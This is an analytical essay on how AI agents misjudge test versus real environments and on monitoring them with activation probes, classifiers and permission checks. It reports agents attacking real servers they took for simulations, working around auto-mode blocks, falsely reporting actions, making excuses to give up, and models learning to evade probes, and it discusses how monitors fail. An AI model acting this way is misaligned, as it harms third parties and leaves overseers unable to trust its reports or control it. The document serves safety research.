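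*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used a trained model of this kind to separate directions for recognising the situation from directions for choosing an action. Steering towards recognition made the model act more as it did under evaluation, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned a test. This shows that unstated awareness can in principle affect behaviour. Stating the awareness strengthened the change, so some of the effect of steering may pass through the model's written reasoning.

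According to the LessWrong post *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0% of cases normally and 8% after subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector. The post treats the 8% as more realistic. It may be, but subtracting the vector could also have weakened the model's restraint directly, rather than by making it less aware of being evaluated.

The UK AI Security Institute tested this possibility by repeating Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, the researchers steered all layers at once during a blackmail scenario. They also built control vectors from unrelated sentences, such as a pair about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf.

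The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector for evaluation and deployment. Pushing towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while pushing towards "top shelf" led the model to state that it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone. The researchers monitored mathematics and tool-use tests to check that steering had not badly damaged the model. General damage also wouldn't explain why opposite pushes had opposite effects.

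The shelf vector may have changed evaluation awareness by accident, since the model's statements about being evaluated changed along with its behaviour. If so, the experiment would still support the idea that awareness restrains blackmail, but the researchers' choice of sentences would have mattered less than they had assumed. The vector could also have changed the statements and the behaviour separately. The institute's researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but they want more work before anyone relies on them. Their early results suggest that steering the model's view of the test's purpose may work at least as well as suppressing awareness.

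Methods also transfer poorly between models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four strategies from Claude system cards on Kimi-K2.5, another open model. Only the strategy that contrasted fiction with reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new strategy could raise or lower awareness but reduced harm at every strength. The paper presents this as evidence that the new direction captures awareness more cleanly. However, a general disturbance to the model might also reduce harm at every strength.

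Anthropic continued this kind of testing in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which examines what happens when researchers suppress internal representations of evaluation awareness, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. To support a safety claim with such results, a company would need to publish the range of misalignment rates under many unrelated vectors as well as the rate under the vector of interest. If half of the unrelated vectors also raised misalignment to 8%, the model's good behaviour would be fragile, but there would be little reason to attribute the increase to evaluation awareness.

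### The missing experiment on agents

No published study appears to have steered an agent's representation of sandbox and production, or of permitted and forbidden resources. Abdelnabi and Salem came closest with their comparison of real and fictional institutions, but they used single requests, and they derived their steering direction from the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In the investigations of the live-internet incidents, researchers inserted text into the transcripts, so the role of the activations remains unknown.

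An experiment could reuse the four kinds of target proposed earlier for a permission probe. The "real" targets would be disposable servers that the researchers own and have connected to the internet. The researchers would use one set of tasks to build a direction for real versus simulated and another for permitted versus forbidden, balancing the examples for each on the other distinction. They would then steer the agent on new tasks, just after a tool result reveals the target, and record whether its next action changes the target, checks who owns it, or leaves it alone.

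Permitted targets are the most useful control. Suppose that the owner has explicitly asked for a file to be deleted from one server, and that deleting the same file from another would be out of scope. A push towards "real" could then have several results:

| What the push does | Deletions on forbidden target | Deletions on permitted target |
|---|---|---|
| Removes "it's only simulated" as an excuse | Fall | Stay about the same |
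| Makes the agent cautious in general | Fall | Fall |
| Damages the agent | Fall | Fall, and harmless steps fail too |
| Has no effect on the decision | Stay the same | Stay the same |

The researchers would also need to push in the opposite direction and try many unrelated vectors, including ones like the shelf vector. Matching these vectors by how much they change the agent's output on neutral text would be fairer than by length alone. A push towards "forbidden" should reduce deletions even on servers that the agent correctly treats as simulated. If the push works only by making the agent treat the server as real, the "forbidden" and "real" directions are not separate.

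The timing of measurement matters more for an agent than for a single response, because a steered agent that writes "this is a live server" can read that sentence for the rest of the run. Its later behaviour may therefore depend on the text even after steering stops. Measuring the agent's next action, with written reasoning switched off in some runs, would help separate the direct effect of steering from the effect of the agent's own notes.

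Anthropic could start with the Mythos 5 transcript. At action 67, about 45% of reruns acted outside the sandbox, and adding signs of a real system to the tool output made no difference. Detecting a fall from 45% to 30% would take about 160 reruns per condition, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. If steering towards "real" caused that fall and steering with unrelated vectors did not, the model's distinction between real and sandboxed systems could affect its decision, and the added signs had probably not changed the representation enough. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have found the wrong direction, chosen the wrong layers or steered too weakly.

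## Using the signal to monitor agents

A probe that is accurate when an agent is about to cross a boundary can serve as an alarm, even if the agent doesn't use the signal itself. AI companies already use activation probes to screen requests to chatbots, and in October 2026 researchers tested one that checks an agent's actions before they run.

### A check before each tool call

A monitor for environment boundaries would run in the harness after the model has finished reasoning and requested a tool call, but before the harness executes the call. It would read the activation at the last token before the call and separately score how strongly it encodes "this target is real" and "this target is outside my scope".

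The right response also depends on how much harm the proposed action could do. Opening a stranger's public web page rarely justifies an interruption, but deleting an account on that site does. The monitor therefore combines the scores with an estimate of the potential harm, then logs the action, asks a person or blocks it, depending on the result.

| Proposed action | "Real" | "Outside scope" | Response |
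|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test on a practice server | Low | Low | Log |
| Open a stranger's public web page | High | High | Log |
| Delete a record from the owner's live shop | High | Low | Ask |
| Log in to a stranger's server with a password found online | High | High | Block |
| The same login, when the agent takes the server for part of an exercise | Low | Low | Log, unless other evidence shows whose server it is |

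Such a monitor could raise three kinds of alarm:

- Overstep: the agent encodes a target as outside its scope and acts on it anyway.
- Mismatch: what the agent writes about the target disagrees with the internal readout.
- False test: the agent encodes a real setting as a test or a simulation.

### Evidence for the overstep alarm

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested something close to the overstep alarm on four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. They wrote 24 kinds of task, each in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or a message from the owner. That fact permits a critical action, such as exporting data, in one version and forbids it in the other. All the tools were mock-ups.

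A linear probe was trained to separate violations from the agent's other actions, and also from the same action in a version of the scenario that permitted it. Without the permitted version for comparison, the probe could have learned to recognise data exports instead of missing permission. On new scenarios it reached an AUROC of 0.94. At the chosen threshold it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of permitted critical actions.

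The first time the probe fires in a run, the monitor steers the model and makes it write that turn again. Each time after that, the monitor sends the action to an approver before it runs.

| Model | Runs with a violation, unmonitored | Runs with a violation, monitored | Permitted work completed, unmonitored | Permitted work completed, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
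| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The unmonitored rates are high because each run restarted just before a point where the agent had originally broken the rule. In ordinary runs, the models broke the rule 2% to 13% of the time. Asking on later flags matters because rewriting one turn often only delayed the violation. In Gemma 4, 70% of the violations prevented this way still happened within six turns.

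The simulated approver in these tests applied the scenario's own permission rule, so it never had to work out whether an action was allowed. It approved 22 of the 51 requests in Gemma 4's forbidden versions, so over 40% of those flags were false alarms. The steering direction came from comparing turns that broke the rule with turns that didn't, so it may not be a direction for permission.

A language model that read the agent's reasoning achieved an AUROC of 0.944, about the same as the probe's. The probe's main advantage was speed, since its check took less than a tenth of a second, while the language model took 33 seconds per action.

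The choice of training examples can change what such a probe detects. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied agents that read web pages or messages containing an attacker's instructions. A probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all other runs perfectly detected whether an agent had seen an attack, but it was poor at predicting whether the agent would obey (AUROC 0.629). The best probe trained only on attacked runs reached 0.853, about the same as a classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text (0.855). Similarly, a boundary probe trained on the wrong comparison could detect that an agent is near a boundary, regardless of whether it is about to cross.

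### Evidence for the mismatch and false-test alarms

The mismatch alarm has weaker support. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's tools sometimes returned "real" where the model wrote "simulated", but nobody knows how often they would do so in an actual simulation. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* describes a more careful way to measure this kind of gap, using question answering. Partway through the model's reasoning, a probe predicts the final answer from the model's activations, and another language model predicts it from the text so far. If the probe is more accurate, the activations contain information about the answer that the reasoning has not yet revealed. This works because both predictions can be checked against the model's final answer, but an agent may never give a final answer about whether a server is real.

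Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent's final report would misrepresent its actions. When they told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, a probe predicted false reports with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a language model reading the reasoning. Without that instruction, a text classifier trained for the task outperformed the probe, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.67. Probes may therefore help most when an agent has a reason to hide something. However, a probe can predict a false report without detecting what the agent believes.

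Some mismatches are visible in the log without a probe. Agents in these experiments sometimes acted first and then asked for permission as if the action were still pending. If the approver refused, the agent could then report that it had not gone ahead. When agents committed a violation after seeing the deciding fact, 70% of the cases followed by such a request led to a false report, compared with 8% of the rest. A monitor that requests permission itself before the action runs removes this opportunity.

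No published study appears to have tested the false-test alarm on agents, and existing probes for telling tests from deployment mostly score single prompts. OpenAI has found models in its internal traffic mistaking real use for a simulation, so the alarm would have real cases to detect.

### When the agent is sincerely wrong

Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a text monitor that reviews its agents' work after the fact. The monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for sabotage and recklessness, followed by a filter. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

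Removing the reasoning from every transcript would create other problems. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought do better than monitors given only the actions. In the internal research model's incident, the text monitor flagged only passages where the model itself had described the harm. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review the transcripts where the two results differ. Whether this is practical depends on how often the monitor flags legitimate security exercises when it is not given the reasoning, a rate Anthropic does not report.

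An internal probe could make the same mistake as the text monitor. If Mythos 5 sincerely took the internet for a replica, its activations would have encoded "simulated", and neither the overstep alarm nor the mismatch alarm would have fired. Fayyazi and colleagues saw this kind of failure on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which tool results contain an attacker's instructions. When the attacker signed the instructions in the user's name, the agents took them as genuine and the probe did not fire. After the researchers refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it helped block attacks, presumably by using a signal other than the agent's belief about permission. A probe may also just reflect the agent's written claims, since removing revealing text sharply lowered probe scores in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*.

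Gao (2026) describes a more general limit in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A fixed model computes its activations from the text it receives, so they can't contain any fact about the current run that the text doesn't. For example, no probe could detect a live network connection that had left no trace in the agent's context. An ideal reader of the same text could always do at least as well as a probe.

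Mythos 5's context did contain such traces, though, and separate copies of the model identified them. A probe that read the activations immediately after each tool result, before the model had explained the evidence away, might therefore have detected more than a probe that read them only at the next tool call. Anthropic could test this on the transcript.

Checking the agent's view against facts it did not supply is more dependable. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts the file operations, processes and network requests that a tool call triggers, then allows or denies each one. After the call, the system tells the agent which ones a language model acting as arbiter refused. If an agent describes the internet as simulated but sends a request to a public address, the log will still contain that request.

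In a sealed exercise, that request alone should set off an alarm, without a probe. A probe would add more where the agent may use the internet for some purposes, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, because a log of connections doesn't show which ones exceed the agent's permission. If the log shows a public server, the probe's readout is "simulated" and the agent is about to publish code there, there are good grounds for the false-test alarm to block it. Evidence that the server is real has to come from the log, not from the operator's description of the environment, since Anthropic's own prompts wrongly ruled out internet access.

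Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of the exercise and to check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity against it. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

### Other safeguards on the three incidents

Anthropic normally turns off some of its safeguards in security tests because they would flag much of the intended work. It replayed three incidents to see what those safeguards would have done. Auto mode, a feature of products such as Claude Code, checks each proposed action before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows it. The cyber classifiers look for hacking of any kind.

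| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Turns flagged by cyber classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Over 40% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Over 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Over 40% |

When auto mode denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried simple ways around a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. Anthropic suggests that auto mode did so badly on the research model because the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Auto mode could therefore also misjudge where the agent was.

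The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs, since one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They triggered on the instructions alone, within the first 7,000 tokens. Even when Anthropic scored only the actions, the classifiers flagged many that the models took before reaching the internet. These results show that the classifiers can detect hacking, but not that they can distinguish an authorised target from a stranger's server.

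Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents but gives no detection rate. Success on the cases that prompted the classifier is also weak evidence that it will catch new ones.

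### Activation probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used activation probes in real products to detect users who ask for help with attacks or weapons. Their results give some idea of what a boundary monitor would cost and where it might fail.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it took less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model classify each request.

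Long prompts were a serious difficulty. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens misses a short attack in a long prompt because the many harmless tokens pull the average down. Using only the highest-scoring tokens finds the attack, but each extra harmless token could also score high by chance. The probe they selected averages the scores within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average.

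| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.52% |
| Probe, highest window (selected) | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
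| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

Another probe, trained directly on long prompts, had a slightly lower overall error than the selected one but cost 22 times as much to train. The researchers also trained on traffic from one Google service and tested on traffic from another. These error rates come from test sets, not live use. The study covered only what users send to the model, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect a problem partway through an agent's run.

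Kramár and colleagues also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads activations from the whole conversation as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second language model reads the text, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so at most 0.05% was wrongly flagged. The trial doesn't show how many harmful requests the system missed.

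The combined system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that read every conversation. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had refused slightly less traffic (0.036%), so the main gains were reduced computation and better resistance to attack. In a separate test, the errors of the probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. This is a good reason to use a boundary probe alongside a text monitor, even if the probe alone is no more accurate.

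Neither company's error rates would apply to environment boundaries, and an alarm threshold chosen on one set of agent tasks can fail even on a similar set. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. On new data, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. A strict threshold depends on the few safe attempts with the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC. The 38 cases were fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set for this test, so the failure to detect any of them is a reason to be cautious about the method but doesn't give a precise detection rate.

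### Training against a probe

Penalising a model in training whenever a probe detects a boundary violation could teach the model to stay within its scope, but it could also teach the model to evade the probe. The model would avoid the penalty just as well if it learned to encode the boundary in a way that the probe no longer detects and kept violating it.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) gives a small example of how using a probe as a reward can go wrong. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, and a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the training reward, the model's performance collapsed. This student project studied correctness in a tiny model, so it is only indirect evidence about boundary probes in large agents. Fayyazi and colleagues did not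 test agents trained to evade their probe, but they cite other work in which activation monitors failed under such training.

A monitor can unintentionally become part of the reward. If it stops a training run and the model then scores nothing for the task, the model has an incentive to avoid detection. When Anthropic added a version of its escape classifier to its reinforcement learning environments, it modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive, but it does not explain how. Training on the chain of thought raises a similar concern, that a model will learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for this reason, but it found that a fraction of its runs had included it by accident.

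A developer who uses a probe in training could keep a second probe in reserve, built from different examples and never used to train the model or choose between versions of it. If the training probe's score fell while the reserve probe still detected violations, the model would probably have learned to avoid the training probe rather than to respect the boundary. If both scores fell, the developer would still have to check the agent's actions, because the same change in the model's activations could have stopped both probes from detecting violations.

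## What false positives would cost

Almost everything an agent does is harmless, so a boundary alarm with even a small error rate on harmless actions can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### Base rates

Suppose agents take one million actions, ten of which cross a boundary, and a probe flags nine of those ten. If the probe has a false positive rate of 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms. At a rate of 0.01%, it raises about 100.

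In general,

share of alarms that are true = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of actions that are crossings), t is the share of crossings the probe catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. In the example, the share is 0.09% when f is 1% and about 8% when f is 0.01%. For half of the alarms to be true, f would have to be about 0.0009%. Improving t matters much less, since a perfect catch rate would add only one true alarm.

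A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC averages over all harmless actions, while the false alarms come from the few with the highest scores. If a probe scores 10,000 of the harmless actions above every crossing and the rest below, its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a crossing also raises 10,000 false alarms. If another probe scores nine of the crossings above every harmless action and the tenth below them all, its AUROC is only 0.90, yet it can catch nine crossings with no false alarms.

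The base rate also varies greatly between settings. The table shows the same probe, with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, applied to the example and to two real collections of agent runs. The figures for the real collections count whole runs instead of actions.

| Setting | Known crossings | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million actions (example) | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
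| UK AI Security Institute's challenge, 122 runs | 10 | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| Anthropic's search, 481 million transcripts | 7 | 6 | 4.8 million | 0.0001% |

The institute ran models without their usual safeguards and gave them internet access, so crossings were common. An alarm that works well there could be useless on ordinary traffic.

A weak signal barely changes such odds. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found signs of doubt in the model's activations at 11.6% of token positions where the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched controls. The text itself contained no hedging. Used as a single alarm, this signal would multiply the odds of a crossing by 11.6/8.2, or about 1.4, raising them from ten in a million to about 14 in a million. This is only an illustration, because the figures are rates per token, not rates of alarms on crossings and harmless actions.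 An alarm could instead count such signs over a longer passage. If tokens were independent, 1,000 of them would contain about 116 hits instead of 82, a fairly clear difference. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so they provide much less evidence than independent ones would.

Developers can raise the share of alarms that are true by first setting aside actions that are unlikely to be crossings. Suppose they use the network log to keep only the actions that contacted a public address, and that this leaves 1,000 of the million actions, including all ten crossings. A 1% false positive rate would then produce about ten false alarms, and nearly half of the alarms would be true. In practice the rate might rise, because the remaining harmless actions look more like crossings. This filter would also miss an agent that used a colleague's password on the same machine.

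### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic used a filter of this kind to look for further incidents. Its original scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. An agent that helped assemble them missed a set that also had access, including the January run of the early Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

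That is less than one serious run per million escalated transcripts, but the rest were not all false positives. The first stage looked for internet access, not wrongdoing, so a transcript in which an agent downloaded a software library with permission was a correct match. Other transcripts may have contained milder crossings. Readers could calculate a false positive rate only if Anthropic reported how many of the 9.2 million transcripts involved no internet access, or how many contained no crossing of any severity.

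Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the search missed little, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Planting transcripts with other kinds of crossing would be a better test.

Having no alarm also does harm, because incidents can go unnoticed for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search this large, and that Anthropic still didn't find an incident from January until August. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

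### Logging, asking and blocking

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each one triggers. If responding to a false alarm costs C and stopping a crossing saves H, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when

true alarms × H > false alarms × C

With nine true alarms and 10,000 false ones, the alarms are worthwhile only if a crossing does about 1,100 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 100 false ones, 11 times is enough. Protecting a customer database could easily justify a retry that takes an agent a few seconds, but it might not justify an hour of an engineer's time for every alarm.

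Logging takes up the time of the people who read the log. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of the monitors on its internal use of Claude flagged about 1% of the traffic it covered. A second stage discarded 95% of these flags, and researchers then reviewed about 50 agent runs a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to review 10,000 alarms.

OpenAI's review load seems to be similar. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the company's internal monitor sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers in roughly five months, or about 46 a week, out of tens of millions of agent runs. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to trigger the monitor, and none reached the highest severity level. The two companies' numbers may depend more on how much people can read than on how often agents misbehave.

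Filtering out false positives also loses real events. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by accident. Anthropic's first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from a staged attack in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer.

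Another way to limit the load is to monitor only a sample of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the company's monitor read only 0.2% of one category of traffic, and that all the cyber incidents that led to a higher risk rating occurred in that category. At that rate, the monitor has a one in 500 chance of reading a given harmful action.

Each question takes up the user's attention, and frequent questions make approval a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

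A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, the automated check described earlier, blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful with their own code than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. The decline could also reflect general tiredness, not just the number of prompts.

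At those rates, people would stop only about 0.5 to 1.5 of the nine crossings the probe detected in the million-action example. They might pay more attention to a rare alarm that gave a specific reason, such as "this server belongs to another company". Fewer questions also let agents work longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

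Turning off the permission questions without a replacement is riskier. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which old instructions led an agent to start other agents with their permission checks disabled. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

Blocking can keep an agent from finishing its work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic tested only 52 dangerous actions, so the true share missed with both stages could be between about 9% and 30%.

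When a false positive blocks an action, the agent usually finds another route, so it loses only one retry. Ending the session would be far more disruptive. If errors were independent, a run with 1,000 checked actions would have a 98% chance of at least one false positive at the 0.4% rate. Anthropic's newer classifier for sandbox escapes does end the task when it fires. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01% per action, it would wrongly end about 17% of harmless runs the length of Mythos 5's, which had nearly 1,900 actions.

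False blocks are easy to mistake for useful ones. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false positives alone could produce that figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would contain a block.

Appeals help find only some wrong blocks. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic banned 11.4 million user accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of wrong bans is unknown because most banned users never appealed.

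Error rates also depend on which actions are being checked. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode wrongly blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions and missed 81% of unacceptable ones. Yet 27 of its 49 blocks were correct, because more than half of the actions were unacceptable. If only ten in a million actions crossed a boundary, Anthropic's much better error rates would produce about eight correct blocks and 4,000 wrong ones.

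Anthropic leaves auto mode and its cyber classifiers out of security tests because they flag so often. The false positives therefore had a serious indirect effect, since neither safeguard was running in the tests where models attacked real systems.

### When the agent misjudges where it is

An agent can make similar errors about its own environment.

| Actual environment | Agent treats it as real | Agent treats it as a test |
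|---|---|---|
| Real | Takes ordinary care | May harm people because it thinks nothing is at stake |
| Test | Loses some time to unnecessary caution | Completes the exercise, but may behave differently in real use |

An agent that mistakes a test for real use does little harm beyond being too cautious. It might ask an unnecessary question or leave an exercise unfinished. But if it is too cautious in a security test, the results can understate what the model can do. Anthropic notes that such tests commonly include realistic details, so an agent that stopped at every realistic target would rarely finish one. Naming the permitted targets avoids most of this problem, because the agent can attack them without deciding whether they are real.

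Mistaking a real system for a test can be far more costly, so an agent should not simply act on whichever possibility seems likelier. If p is the probability that a target is real, attacking it makes sense only when

(1 − p) × V > p × H

where V is the value of finishing the exercise and H is the harm of attacking a real target. Mythos 5 once put p at 5%, which would justify an attack only if the harm were less than 19 times the value of finishing. When questioned, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, which raises the limit to between 49 and 99 times. A captured flag is one data point in a test, so publishing malware would have been hard to justify at any of these estimates.

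Ivanov, who has built alignment tests designed to be indistinguishable from real use, is less worried about this kind of error. The tests are designed this way so that models' behaviour in them is informative, and Ivanov considers it "an acceptable byproduct" if models then suspect a test during real use. This is reasonable if suspicion makes a model more careful, but it can also make a model less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when real consequences seem absent, and Mythos 5's reasoning was of this kind.

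### Acting the same either way

Developers could instead train agents to act the same way whether or not they think they are in a test. Mistakes about the environment would then matter much less, because agents would decide what to do based on permission and possible damage, as though every effect were real. They would still have to distinguish a practice server they have been asked to attack from a stranger's server.

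Better instructions can achieve part of this. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured sandbox allows access, the statement is false but the instruction still applies.

Training probably helps too, since the newer Claude models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severe actions even in environments they had concluded were fake. It is less certain whether this training hurts usability. Employees preferred the version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that reward accepting failure, but that version was also newly penalised for asking unnecessary questions, which may explain the preference. Anthropic no longer thinks the tasks did much to make the model lazy.

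A model could still learn to stop too readily. In 18.6% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, the model made up an excuse to give up, while in 0.5% it used the excuse that the situation wasn't real. Rewarding a model for accepting failure could teach it to make more excuses for giving up, unless training also includes tasks that look impossible but aren't.

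An agent's consistency is also hard to verify, because a test shows only how the agent behaves in tests. A commenter on *A framework for eval awareness* objects that many evaluations are meant to avoid having to trust a model not to behave strategically. Assuming consistency would defeat that purpose. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR was uncertain about the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals, because artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them.

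Removing signs of test awareness from the training data may not stop that awareness from rising. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a small training run meant to reduce scheming. Test awareness rose during the run even though the team had filtered out every example that showed it.

Steering offers a partial check. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. If the steering changed only awareness, the model had been behaving somewhat better because it recognised the tests. But the UK institute's experiment with sentences about bookshelves showed that steering with unrelated vectors can also change behaviour.

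Comparing matched tasks from tests and real use would measure consistency more directly, but crossings are rare, so the comparison would need a lot of data. If agents crossed a boundary ten times per million actions in tests and twenty times per million in real use, detecting the difference would take about 2.4 million actions from each setting, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to correctly identify which of those actions were crossings.
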